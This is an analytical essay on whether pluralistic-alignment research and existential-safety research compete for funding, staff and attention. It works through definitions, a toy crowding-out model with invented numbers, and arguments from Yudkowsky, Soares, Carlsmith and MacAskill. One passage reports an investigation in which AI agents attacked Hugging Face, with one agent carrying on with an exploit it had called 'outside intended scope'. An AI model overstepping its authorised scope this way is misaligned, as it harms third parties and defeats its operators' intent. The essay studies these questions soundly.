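# Whether Pluralistic Alignment and Existential-Safety Research Compete for Money, People and Attention

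## What are the two kinds of research, and when does one come at the other's expense?

Pluralistic alignment is research on making AI systems reflect or serve people whose values and viewpoints differ. Existential-safety research aims to prevent AI from causing harm at least as bad as human extinction. Both now mostly study large language models, programs trained first to predict what comes next in vast amounts of text and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. People often group both under "AI alignment", the wider attempt to make AI systems act as humans intend.

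Researchers in pluralistic alignment might ask whether a chatbot with millions of users treats religious conservatives and secular liberals equally well. Those in existential safety might ask whether a future system could escape its operators' control, or help a small group make a weapon that kills most of humanity. Money, skilled staff and public attention are limited, and people on each side have accused the other of using up what their own work needs. Whether they are right depends on facts about budgets and careers, and on what they mean by "takes resources from", which can stand for several claims that need different evidence.

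### How a model can be pluralistic

Companies usually turn a raw language model into an assistant through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and training then pushes the assistant towards answers that the second model scores highly. If 60 raters in 100 prefer a blunt answer and 40 prefer a cautious one, the assistant tends to give everybody the blunt one. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Sorensen, Moore and colleagues object that this treats differences between people as noise, when the differences are information about what people value. They propose three ways for a model to be pluralistic. The field still uses their terms, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) repeats all three definitions.

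One question will do for all three. Should the law let a terminally ill patient die with a doctor's help?

An **Overton pluralistic** model shows the range of reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", a political science term for the ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Asked about assisted dying, the model would present the argument from personal freedom, the view that the law should allow the practice only under strict safeguards, the fear that old or disabled patients would feel pressured to choose death, and the conviction that a doctor must never kill. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. If W(x) is the set of all reasonable answers to a question x, a model M is Overton pluralistic if M(x) = W(x).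 Viewpoint balance, the fair treatment of opposing political or moral views in an AI system's answers, comes closest to this form of pluralism.

A **steerable** model adopts a perspective that someone chooses for it. It would oppose the law if told to answer as a Catholic moral theologian, and would probably support it if told to answer as a follower of John Stuart Mill, in each case giving the reasons that go with that perspective. Formally, the model takes a question x and an attribute a, and its answer M(x, a) has to follow from a. Personalization, where a chatbot adapts to one user's values, is also a form of steering.

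A **distributional** model matches a population's spread of answers. Suppose 60% of a country's adults say yes to a question, 30% say no and 10% are unsure. If a researcher asks the model that question a thousand times, for a one-word answer each time, about 600 of the answers should be yes, 300 no and 100 "unsure". Such a model is useful for simulating opinion surveys, but of little use to a customer who wants the same reliable answer every time.

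These forms can conflict. An Overton answer presents a minority position in full, while a distributional model gives it only as often as people in the population hold it, and Sorensen and colleagues accept that a single model may not be able to satisfy every definition. Each form also requires a decision that training cannot settle. Someone must decide which answers are reasonable, which perspectives a user may choose (most developers would refuse hate speech), or which population the model should match when its users live everywhere. A bad choice can give a fringe view too much weight or reduce a group to a stereotype, and a distributional model will repeat a prejudice if it is common.

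Sorensen and colleagues also tested whether ordinary alignment training makes models less pluralistic. They gave several models multiple-choice questions from international opinion surveys before and after such training, and measured how far each model's spread of answers was from that of real respondents, using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero when the two spreads are identical. The distance from American respondents rose from 0.36 to 0.52 for Google's Gemma 7B and from 0.37 to 0.53 for Meta's Llama 2 13B. GPT-3 hardly changed on the American comparison (0.40 to 0.42) and came closer to people on a personality questionnaire, though the researchers were unsure that the two GPT-3 models were a true before-and-after pair. The models are small and by now old, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. They do raise the possibility that one branch of alignment can set another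 back even when it takes no money from it, which matters for any dispute over resources.

All three forms concern the model's output. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) calls this outcome pluralism and contrasts it with procedural pluralism, which concerns who frames the problem, who picks the categories and evidence, who combines the views, and who can revise or appeal the result. A company could release a flawless Overton pluralistic chatbot and still decide alone what counts as reasonable. When critics say that the field neglects the question of whose values AI follows, some mean the model's answers and others mean who makes these decisions, and progress on one need not bring progress on the other.

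### Existential safety and its difference from alignment

The term "existential safety" owes much to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), which examined 29 directions in technical AI research for their possible benefit to human survival. In a follow-up essay, Critch defines AI existential safety slightly more generally, as preventing AI technology from posing risks that are morally comparable to human extinction, or worse. This definition can include disasters that people survive, possibly a permanent worldwide tyranny.

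Critch uses "alignment" in a narrower sense, to mean getting an AI system to do what a person or institution wants. He calls it intent alignment if the system only has to try, and impact alignment if it has to succeed. Under either definition, the person or institution could be anyone. A system with perfect intent alignment would serve a dictator as readily as a doctor, so a world full of such systems could still end in catastrophe.

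Critch worries less about bad users than about many institutions running many AI systems that all interact. Most alignment research studies one person with one system, but he expects the danger to come from these interactions. Suppose that AI systems perform an operation a million times, and that any single instance could set off a disaster. To be even 55% sure that none does, society needs each instance to be safe with a probability of about 99.99994% (0.9999994^1,000,000 ≈ 0.55). Nobody can establish that level of safety by watching how one assistant behaves with one user.

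Critch goes further and argues that progress in alignment can make matters worse. A better-aligned system is easier to sell, so companies deploy it sooner, and governments have less time to agree on treaties before powerful systems are everywhere. He admits that many of his colleagues would dislike this view, and one can reasonably reply that companies might also rush to deploy unaligned systems. The argument at least shows that whether research helps alignment and whether it helps existential safety are separate questions, which is easy to forget when both are called safety.

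The word "extinction" rarely appears in budgets or job titles. AI companies and governments test whether models could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, and such harms could be enormous without ending the species. "Catastrophic-risk work" is the better name for this larger body of research and testing, which includes work against extinction. Writers on AI often fail to distinguish catastrophic from existential risk. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of both critics and believers using "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably. The distinction matters when counting money or staff, because a company's whole biosecurity team belongs to catastrophic-risk work, while only part of what it does bears on human survival.

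### What each side might mean

Some critics argue that work on pluralistic alignment, particularly on viewpoint balance, takes resources away from preventing catastrophe. Others argue that focusing on catastrophe neglects the question of who controls AI's values.

Some people object to the aim of pluralistic alignment, and would do so even if it required no resources. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, call the program "dangerous if taken as the main directive", because many values that people hold lead to corruption, falsehood or misery. They want developers to insist on competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness everywhere, and to allow pluralism only within those limits.

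Accusations that one kind of research comes at the other's expense tend to make several claims at once. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct what they call the Distraction Argument, which holds that talk of existential risk diverts "attention and resources" from the harms of present AI. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, state a similar argument in terms of talent, funding and attention. Both versions contrast existential risk with present harms in general, so they concern pluralistic alignment only indirectly. A newspaper's attention and a foundation's money can move separately, and these accusations contain at least four distinct claims.

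Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative that someone gives up by using a resource. If ten engineers spend a year on viewpoint balance, the opportunity cost might be a year of research into models that deceive their operators, even if the engineers' managers would never have assigned them that research. Every use of a scarce resource has an opportunity cost, so pointing one out does little to show that anything went wrong.

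One kind of work crowds out another when a rise in resources for the first causes a fall in resources for the second. To support a claim of crowding out, someone has to say what would have happened otherwise. If those ten engineers would otherwise have spent the year on better advertising, then work on viewpoint balance crowded out advertising and took nothing from catastrophic-risk work, even though deception research was the best thing they could have done instead.

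According to the distraction claim, attention to one danger reduces attention to another, whether or not money or staff move. A parliamentary committee could spend a whole hearing on political bias in chatbots and never reach biological weapons, while every company's safety budget stays the same. Staff can also move without public attention changing, as when a company transfers three people between teams and no newspaper reports it. In response to the Distraction Argument, Swoboda and colleagues write that attention and resources are "not always zero-sum", though they grant that some trade-offs may exist.

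A problem is neglected if it receives little work, whatever the reason. Funders often use neglectedness as a sign of how much additional work would achieve, reasoning that the tenth researcher on a problem has easier questions left to answer than the thousandth. But a problem can be neglected without having a rival, perhaps because nobody thought of it or journal editors found it dull. A large field can also lose staff to another field and still be far from neglected.

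*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024. In 91% of them, the review found no specific group of people whose values the system should follow, and 79% never define or describe what they mean by "values". The sample reflects only the mainstream of the field up to 2024, because the researchers drew it from papers that cite four well-known works on training models with human preferences or feedback, and ranked the candidates by citations. Pairs of readers agreed about 80% of the time on whether a paper states whose values it means, which is only fair agreement after allowing for chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.30). Still, 91% is high enough that the pattern of neglect would hold despite quite a few misreadings.

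The mainstream did neglect the question, but Smart and colleagues' count doesn't test whether existential safety was the cause. They see a pressure to neglect the question in papers that treat alignment as a way to avert catastrophe or a step towards superintelligence, and they may be right. Their count shows what researchers left out, but not what they would have written if people had worried less about extinction. The figure would still be 91% if researchers had simply followed the habits of machine learning, where a dataset of preferences is easier to get than a theory of value.

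### A test for crowding out

Crowding out is the claim with the clearest practical consequence for managers and funders, since it implies that growth in one kind of research causes a loss in the other. Let c be the share of each added unit of pluralism work that would otherwise have gone to catastrophic-risk work. Let s be the spillover, the amount of catastrophic-risk work that each unit of pluralism work also does. Each added unit of pluralism work changes the total amount of catastrophic-risk work by s − c. Judged by catastrophic risk alone, the charge of crowding out holds only if c exceeds s.

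In a hypothetical example, a company adds 10 researcher-years of pluralism work, taking 3 from catastrophic-risk work and 7 from product work, so c = 0.3. If a year of pluralism work does as much against catastrophe as a tenth of a year of dedicated work, perhaps because both need good ways to check whether a model follows instructions, then s = 0.1. The company loses 3 researcher-years of catastrophic-risk work and gains the equivalent of 1 through spillover, for a net loss of 2. If it had taken only half a researcher-year from catastrophic-risk work, c would be 0.05 and the company would have a net gain of 0.5. Two people who strongly disagree about whether pluralism harms safety may therefore disagree only about the value of c.

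Spillover can also be negative. If pluralism work makes chatbots acceptable in more countries and so leads companies to deploy powerful systems sooner, then Critch's worry about alignment applies to pluralism as well. With s = −0.1 and c = 0, ten researcher-years of pluralism work would do as much damage as losing one researcher-year of catastrophic-risk work, even if nobody changed jobs. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains the company's public document on how its models should behave, says that the company invests in gathering public input "to help keep humanity in control of how AI is used". That would make s positive, but it is a company's account of its own motives and can't be used to estimate the size of s.

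The value of c is even harder to estimate, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a company's catastrophic-risk team shrinks by three people in the year its pluralism team grows by ten. The three may have moved to the pluralism team, or they may have left for a competitor, in which case c could be zero. c can also change as a team grows, since the first ten hires might displace product work and the next ten might displace safety research. It could even be negative, if public interest in whose values AI follows brought new money into both kinds of research.

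The test so far gives pluralism no worth of its own. Hardly anybody believes that. Plenty of people want fair treatment from a chatbot whether or not it makes extinction less likely. So let a researcher-year of pluralism work be worth 1, and let a researcher-year of catastrophic-risk work be worth w. Each added year of pluralism work then yields

1 + w(s − c).

With c = 0.3, s = 0.1 and w = 4, this comes to 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The company has crowded out some catastrophic-risk work and does less of it overall, but the change was still worthwhile. The result falls to zero at w = 5. At w = 10 it is 1 − 2 = −1, and the company should have left its staff where they were.

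| Case (all numbers invented) | c | s | Change in catastrophic-risk work from 10 researcher-years of pluralism work | Total value per year if w = 4 | Total value per year if w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three years taken from catastrophic-risk work | 0.3 | 0.1 | −2 | 0.2 | −1 |
| Half a year taken | 0.05 | 0.1 | +0.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Nothing taken, but faster deployment does harm | 0 | −0.1 | −1 | 0.6 | 0 |

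Showing that crowding out occurs therefore does not prove that resources are misallocated. The calculation also assigns no value to the lost product work. A company's shareholders would dispute that, and any value given to the work must be subtracted from the result.

The answer depends heavily on w, and people disagree about it by orders of magnitude. Someone who counts the loss of all future generations and thinks catastrophe fairly likely might set w at 1,000, in which case a gap of just over a thousandth between c and s is enough to decide against pluralism. Someone who regards extinction from AI as a fantasy will put w near zero and will not care what c is. A study of budgets cannot resolve their disagreement about w, but either of them could use it to check whether their preferred conclusion follows.

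Catastrophic-risk work can likewise be accused of coming at the expense of pluralism. Let c′ be the share of each added unit of catastrophic-risk work that would otherwise have gone to pluralism, and s′ the amount of pluralism work that such a unit does anyway. Judged by pluralism alone, this accusation holds only if c′ exceeds s′. The value of c′ doesn't depend on c. A company might pay for a pluralism team out of its product budget and later shrink that team to pay for a biosecurity team, in which case only its catastrophic-risk work would have come at the other's expense.

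*Who is AGI for and who benefits from AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong about artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level ability), frames the complaint in economic terms. It asks about the opportunity costs of "not intentionally including extreme levels of human diversity early on", and compares this with medical research, which long left women out of studies that bore on their health. The comparison makes a decent case for opportunity cost and neglect but not for crowding out, since medicine did not leave women out in order to fund research on something more serious. The survey experiments by Sorensen and colleagues suggest that s′ could be negative wherever catastrophic-risk work relies on standard alignment training, if that training still narrows the spread of a model's answers.

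With the earlier figures applied to the reverse case (c′ = 0.3 and s′ = 0.1), each added year of catastrophic-risk work yields w − 0.2, so it is a misallocation only if w is below 0.2. Growth in pluralism work was a misallocation only if w was above 5. For any w between those values, each field can correctly accuse the other of crowding it out, but neither field's growth is a mistake. The range is this wide because both fields take most of their new staff from product work. If a fixed pot of money served only these two fields, c and c′ would both be 1 and the range would be much narrower.

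### Why the evidence is mostly about ethics and safety

Nobody can assign values to c and s for pluralistic alignment without records of who worked on what and what they would have done instead, and companies and funders seldom publish such detail. Researchers have mostly measured a related divide between two research communities: AI ethics, which centres on present harms and justice, and AI safety, which centres on control of advanced systems and on catastrophe. Roytburg and Miller trace AI safety to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and AI ethics to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science. The communities have their own conferences and vocabularies, so an outsider can count their papers, grants and press mentions.

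AI ethics can be a poor proxy for pluralistic alignment. Both concern whose values a system serves, but their methods can differ greatly. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to use reinforcement learning from human feedback to train a single small model to give several defensible perspectives. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) supplies a new dataset of human preferences for similar training. An engineer who makes models refuse dangerous requests would recognise most of these tools.

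AI companies also do some of the work. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world on how its models should behave, compared their views with its Model Spec, and changed the document in response to some of the disagreements. Some of the critics work at AI companies too. Smart and colleagues write much as AI ethics researchers do, but several of them work at Google Research or Google DeepMind.

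In Roytburg and Miller's study of who writes papers with whom, the label given to pluralism research can depend on the wording of the abstract. They sorted conference papers with 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and scored each paper by dividing its safety matches by all its matches. Neither list has a keyword for pluralism. "Human feedback" is on the safety list and "participatory AI" is on the ethics list. A language model then did a second round of filtering, with instructions that put value alignment under safety. A paper that trains a chatbot on the preferences of people from twenty cultures can count as pure safety if its abstract mentions human feedback, or as pure ethics if it mentions participatory AI instead. If it mentions both, it is mixed.

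The choice of keywords is defensible for the question that Roytburg and Miller asked, but a shift of papers or money from ethics to safety could hide growth in pluralistic alignment if that growth is counted as safety. A finding that ethics and safety don't compete would be just as hard to apply to pluralistic alignment and existential safety. A scholar of discrimination law would be unlikely to otherwise spend the year testing whether models can help with biological weapons, so c between those two jobs is probably close to zero. An engineer who trains models on diverse preferences could move to a catastrophic-risk team far more easily. For her, c could be much higher, and so could s, because more of what she learns would be useful to that team.

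## Can the question of whose values AI follows wait until AI can be aligned at all?

An engineer who could do either kind of work has to decide which is more urgent. Some people who fear extinction would say that the question of whose values AI follows can wait, because nobody yet knows how to make a very capable AI follow anyone's. If they are right, people doing pluralism work now could do much more good by working on catastrophic risk, even when their current work takes no money or staff from that field.

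### The argument for waiting

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, make the argument bluntly on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One of the site's answers to readers' questions, *Aligned to whom?*, is about the values of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost every mental task.

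Yudkowsky and Soares call the question "moot" at present. They argue that humanity "isn't able to get any particular goals into an AI", and that if anyone rushes to build a superintelligence in this state of ignorance, it will kill everyone, whatever values its makers hold. If both claims are true, even a perfect theory of whose values to follow would not prevent this, because nobody could put those values into the AI.

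The claim about goals has some recent support. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, into an attack on the company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own). One agent wrote that the exploit was "outside intended scope", noted that its peers were doing it anyway, and carried on. It evidently recognised what its operators intended but didn't act accordingly. But Sorensen and colleagues' survey experiments showed that training does change how models behave, so the claim is too strong if it means that developers have no influence at all. It is more defensible to say that they can't rely on that influence in situations that training didn't cover.

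The argument for waiting depends more on the claim that failure would kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for this claim in the book but only state it in their answer. Many people reject it, and anyone who expects a failed attempt to end in a damaging accident has much less reason to put off the question of whose values AI follows.

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to halt the development of superintelligence, rather than everyone to switch to technical alignment research. They point out that countries can agree on a ban without agreeing on values, because most people want life on Earth to continue. They also think that asking now whose values AI should follow does harm, because a government that believes the winner of the race will choose the world's values has a reason to race. In their view, superintelligence "is a suicide button, and not a genie in a lamp", and the winner would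 die with everyone else.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect the question to matter later. They call it "a problem that, frankly, we would love to have", and say that arguments about principles and trade-offs would be important to resolve once humanity could aim a superintelligence precisely. They propose coherent extrapolated volition, in which the AI would look for what people would agree on if they knew more and were more the people they wish they were. Where people would still disagree, it would look for shared principles for handling the disagreement. Yudkowsky and Soares would include all living humans, mainly because this is the obvious default for people who would otherwise argue about whom to include. They mention the idea to reassure readers that a tolerable answer may exist, and add that it would be foolish to let a debate about it derail a ban.

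The argument for waiting depends on the halt, because people can safely postpone a question only if they will have time to answer it later. With a halt, humanity could spend decades on values after learning to aim a superintelligence and before building one. In a race, a company might learn to aim its system a few weeks before deploying it, and its own staff would choose the values. Someone who rejects the halt but still calls the question moot therefore needs another reason to think waiting is safe.

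Großmann objects to the institute's call for a stop "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved" because he sees alignment as a continuing task with no final solution. He relies partly on a proof that no procedure can always decide whether an AI system able to run any computation meets a given alignment requirement on every possible input. He concedes that such proofs concern the worst case and leave room for guarantees about restricted systems. Engineers certify aircraft without checking every possible flight, so "solved" could reasonably mean "reliable enough", though somebody would still have to decide how reliable that is. Yudkowsky and Soares could also reply that a halt with no end is better than extinction.

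### Aiming an AI and choosing its aim

The argument depends on separating two jobs, getting an AI to try to do something and choosing what it should try to do. The usual version of this separation comes from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, who uses "alignment" to mean only intent alignment, which is when an AI is trying to do what its operator wants. An aligned AI can still make factual mistakes, such as buying apples because it wrongly believes its operator prefers them to oranges. It can also make moral mistakes, because working out what is right is a different problem.

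The terms "aimability" and "goalcraft" mark a similar distinction. Aimability is the ability to make an AI do what its creator, owner or user intends, whether good or bad. Goalcraft is the study of which goals would lead to the best outcomes. Aimability can be improved without knowing which goals the AI will be given, just as a gunsmith can make a rifle more accurate without knowing what its owner will shoot at.

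Pluralistic alignment involves both goalcraft and aimability. Deciding which answers about assisted dying count as reasonable is goalcraft. Getting a model to present all of them every time is aimability, and so is getting a steerable model to keep to the perspective a user chose. The argument for waiting applies at most to goalcraft. An engineer who works out how to make a model reliably follow any of fifty specified perspectives is doing some of the work that Yudkowsky and Soares say nobody can yet do, though on much weaker systems than the ones they fear.

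The distinction also doesn't settle which job should come first. Christiano at first called many of the problems outside his definition much less urgent. In the discussion that followed, he withdrew the remark, saying that a definition shouldn't set priorities and that it wasn't obvious that alignment in his sense deserved higher priority. The person who proposed the word "goalcraft" also called for more of it. The proposer thought aimability already drew plenty of researchers, because they could improve a metric and publish a paper, and feared that a habit of not discussing goals would leave the choice of goals to someone unscrupulous.

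*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of the research, also finds that work concentrates on the technical side and warns that this risks neglecting important parts of the problem. That is evidence of neglect, but it can't show that putting technical work first is wrong, because someone who thinks the question of values can wait would say that researchers have their priorities right.

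### How much does it matter which future the survivors get?

The case for waiting also depends on the value judgement that survival matters far more than which future the survivors get. In one online exchange, a defender of this view argued that almost everything people stand to gain comes from reaching some utopia instead of dying, and very little from reaching the right one. A critic replied that some people's utopias may be worse than death to others. The defender conceded this but expected the people likely to launch such an AI to choose something tolerable. The defender then asked whether the critic would prefer extinction to a gamble on the values of somebody now at an AI company.

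A small formula shows what they disagree about. Let extinction be worth 0 and a good future 100. Let p be the chance that humanity survives, q the chance that the survivors get the good future, and w the value of the future they get otherwise. The expected value is

V = p[100q + (1 − q)w].

Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds (100q + (1 − q)w)/100. Raising the chance of the good future by one percentage point adds p(100 − w)/100. The table shows both gains when p and q are each 0.5.

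| The other future (all numbers invented) | w | Gain from one point on p | Gain from one point on q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly as good as the good one | 80 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| No better than extinction | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Worse than extinction | −50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The defender has something like the top row in mind, and the critic something like the bottom row. At these odds, the priority changes exactly when w falls below zero, meaning the other future is worse than everyone being dead. At w = −100, raising the chance of survival by a point adds no value, because the good and bad futures cancel out.

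The table assumes that raising p by a point takes as much work as raising q by a point. If it doesn't, the gains need adjusting. For a year of survival work and a year of work on values to be worth the same at w = 80, the work on values would have to raise q by nine times as many points as the survival work raises p. At w = −50, the survival work would have to raise p by three times as many points as the work on values raises q.

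Yudkowsky and Soares would also reject p = 0.5 as far too hopeful for a world that races ahead. With p at 0.05, q at 0.5 and w at −50, a point on p adds 0.25 and a point on q adds only 0.075. A pessimist about survival can accept everything the critic said and still put survival first. For an optimist with p at 0.9, q at 0.5 and w at 0, a point on q adds 0.9 and a point on p adds only 0.5, even though no future in the calculation is worse than extinction. People's priorities can depend as much on how likely they think survival is as on how bad they think the wrong utopia would be.

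The philosopher William MacAskill sides with the optimist in *Introducing Better Futures* (2025). For illustration, he supposes an 80% chance of survival this century and a surviving future worth 10% of the best feasible one. Removing the danger to survival would then gain 2% of the best feasible value (0.2 × 10%), while making the surviving future as good as possible would gain 72% (0.8 × 90%), or 36 times as much. This gap depends mainly on the 10% figure. If he had valued the surviving future at 80% of the best, each gain would be 16%. His model also can't settle the critic's case, because it assumes that the future is on average better than extinction.

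MacAskill claims only that the two aims are of similar priority, because improving the future may be much harder than protecting it. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a more formal supplement, says that if the case for improving the future fails, it probably fails on tractability. People already want to survive, so evidence of danger can attract a lot of money, and a single company can pay for alignment research. Many ways of improving the future need regulation, perhaps by several countries at once. However, Forethought's subject is far wider than pluralistic alignment. Its examples include rights for AI systems and the governance of space, while training a chatbot to present opposing views doesn't require an international agreement.

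Forethought also points out that survival and the quality of the future may be correlated. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19% of the best possible one, or badly run, with a 38% risk and a future worth 1%. On average, the future is worth 10%. But if someone averts a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that the world is the badly run one, so the future they save is worth only 1.9% on average. Preventing catastrophe is then about a fifth as valuable as the 10% average suggests. These figures are invented, but the formula above leaves out any such correlation because it lets p rise while q stays the same.

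The choice of values could also affect survival directly. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad doubt that human preferences are a safe target. Given how people have treated one another, they think an AI that follows those preferences "could just as easily cause catastrophe as prevent it". They don't estimate how likely that is, and "just as easily" is a strong conclusion to draw from humanity's moral record. But if they are even partly right, aiming a superintelligence perfectly at people's current preferences would not secure p. Critch's belief that many well-aligned systems could still cause a disaster together also counts against the assumption that alignment secures p.

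### The poisoned banana

Philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes catastrophe from AI seriously but still thinks the question "aligned with whom?" deserves an answer. In an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, he describes how the question frustrates people who share Yudkowsky's outlook. When they say that everyone is about to die and their listener asks who will be in charge, he has them reply, "You're fighting over the poisoned banana!"

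He has some sympathy with them, because the question can divide people who need to cooperate, it can encourage a race, and it won't matter if everyone is dead. He compares those who insist on it to Cersei in *Game of Thrones*, who stays behind to secure her family's throne while others march north to fight an army that threatens the whole realm. But he notes that comparing AI to the invading army assumes much of what sceptics such as the economist Robin Hanson dispute.

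Carlsmith's main reason for taking the question seriously is that a standard argument for fearing AI applies to people as well. Yudkowsky has argued that value is fragile, meaning that a future that keeps nearly everything people care about but loses boredom, say, or contact with reality may be worth almost nothing. The underlying idea is that two goals can lead to the same actions in ordinary life but to very different outcomes when pursued to the extreme. A classical utilitarian, who wants as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, and a negative utilitarian, who cares only about reducing suffering, might both give to the same hospital. With unlimited power, the classical utilitarian would fill the universe with bliss, while the negative utilitarian would empty it of everything that could suffer.

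Yudkowsky has given two examples of futures that have lost their value: the endless repetition of one perfect experience, and a blissful life inside a simulation. Carlsmith has friends whose values allow for such futures. People might come to agree if they reflected for long enough, and coherent extrapolated volition partly relies on this, but Carlsmith regards it as a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

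If value is that fragile, w is close to zero for any future shaped by someone else's values. Someone who fears AI mainly because value is fragile can't also assume that almost any future chosen by humans would be nearly as good as the best one. They can still put survival first, but they need another reason, such as a very low p or evidence that people differ from one another much less than they differ from an AI.

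Carlsmith himself doubts that human differences are so destructive. He expects that many people would do far better with the universe than an AI that wanted only to make paperclips, the usual example of a worthless goal. He is more interested in how people live among others they would never trust with the universe, which they do partly by making sure that nobody gets it. On this view, alignment is as much about the balance of power as about values, so research on how a few people might use AI to seize power becomes relevant. He adds that a balance isn't enough by itself, since a world of competing paperclip-making AIs could still have no living humans in it. Some of the power has to belong to agents with decent values. If he is right, the most urgent part of the question is how to stop anyone from imposing a single answer.

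### If the two problems can't be separated

Engineers can leave the choice of values for later only if the methods they develop now will work with whatever values people eventually choose. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, calls this assumption the "simple thesis" and doubts it. Reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise a total reward, which resembles utilitarianism. Rights, however, forbid some acts no matter how much total good those acts would do, and Gabriel suspects that it may be hard to guarantee that an agent trained to maximise reward will respect them. His example is now dated because developers also train models on principles written in ordinary language, which makes rights easier to state but doesn't guarantee that a model will respect them.

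*Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) adds the more practical reason that different targets need data of different cost and reliability. A developer can learn what one user wants by asking her, but learning what a country wants requires a representative sample and some way of combining conflicting answers. A method that works for the user may be of little help with the country.

Peli Grietzer, in a 2024 essay for the AI Objectives Institute, where he was a research fellow, calls the belief in full separation "content indifference". He accepts that researchers might discover a generic way of pointing an AI at any goal, perhaps by reading it from people's brains. But he thinks it equally plausible that some values will be easy to specify with one training method and almost impossible with another. That would harm pluralism if the methods researchers settle on first happen to suit a single average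 preference. Sorensen and colleagues' finding that ordinary alignment training can narrow a model's spread of answers lends this worry some support. It is still only a possibility, and neither Gabriel nor Grietzer identifies a value that later developers couldn't install because earlier ones had ignored it.

A defender of waiting could grant all of this and reply that survival requires very little moral content, since nearly every moral system forbids killing everyone. Gabriel allows for this reply by distinguishing a minimalist aim, which ties AI to some plausible scheme of values and avoids unsafe outcomes, from the maximalist aim of following the best scheme. If the first workable method suited utilitarians better than believers in rights, the believers in rights would have a serious complaint, but they would have survived and could still raise it.

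The reply is good when safety and openness to different values conflict. But when two methods look equally safe, it is no reason to ignore which can serve more people's values. Gabriel suggests researchers deliberately design for such openness. That is work to do now, and it doesn't require anyone to decide whose values should win.

### If early choices are hard to undo

Waiting is also risky if the answer becomes harder to change in the meantime. Grietzer notes that early AI will affect the beliefs, ideologies and economic conditions under which people build later AI. Großmann describes a similar process, "performative target shift", in which an AI system changes the values by which people will later judge it. In his example, constant contact with AI could gradually make people more willing to let it act for itself. A chatbot that always left out one side of the debate about assisted dying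 could have a similar effect if its users came to think the remaining views were the full range and judged later chatbots balanced for repeating them. Großmann shows how such a shift could happen, but he doesn't measure one.

The counterargument is that most early choices will turn out not to matter. Companies replace their models often, and OpenAI has already revised its Model Spec after consulting the public. Forethought admits that early work on some long-term questions is more likely to be irrelevant, and that more capable AI may later do much of it. It would therefore often discount the value of such work heavily, but says the value can remain high even after a 90% discount because "some windows of opportunity close early".

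That makes it important to know which choices are permanent. The wording of a chatbot's answer about abortion can be changed later, but a decision about who may change the goals of a system that nobody can later switch off could be permanent. MacAskill uses "viatopia" to mean a state of society in which existential risk is very low, many moral views can flourish, many futures remain open, and people make major decisions through careful reflection. Aiming for viatopia would mean leaving the final choice of values for later while working now to keep that choice available. Even this aim isn't neutral, since someone who believes that one moral law already binds everybody may not want many futures left open.

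Yudkowsky and Soares also reply that talk about who will choose a superintelligence's values speeds up the race and so makes catastrophe more likely. In terms of the crowding-out test, they are claiming that s, the spillover, is negative. This is plausible for governments that discuss superintelligence as a prize. It is hard to see how it applies to testing whether a chatbot treats religious conservatives and secular liberals equally well, and most of the pluralistic alignment research described so far is closer to this kind of testing.

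### Systems already in use

Her work also answers a question that has already arisen. Millions of people ask chatbots about religion, politics and how to live, and every model answers in some way, whether or not its developer thought about whose values the answers reflect. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) treats alignment as a class of problems within the wider difficulty of coordinating agents with different goals and information. A chatbot that advises patients on behalf of a hospital can already present such a problem.

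People who favour waiting can accept this and keep most of their position. Some say that a system that controls traffic lights may serve whoever bought it, and that humanity's wider values become urgent only for an AI that could reshape the world. On that view, fairness in current chatbots is an ordinary consumer or political issue, which society can handle as it handles bias in newspapers, without needing the people who work to prevent extinction.

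This division of labour is reasonable, but it limits the argument for waiting. Yudkowsky and Soares give a strong reason not to make a ban on superintelligence depend on agreement about its values, but a much weaker one to stop making present models fair to people who disagree, because those models already have users and their developers can influence what they say. Whether the engineer should do that work or leave it to someone else depends on how much she could add to preventing catastrophe instead, and on who would replace her.

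## Does a focus on existential risk neglect who controls AI's values?

A few employees of AI companies are already deciding whose values AI follows, while researchers debate whether that question can wait. In a February 2026 interview, MacAskill said that "a handful of AI companies" now decide how AI systems use their discretion. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, added that only a few people inside those companies have primary responsibility for the models' personality, and MacAskill agreed.

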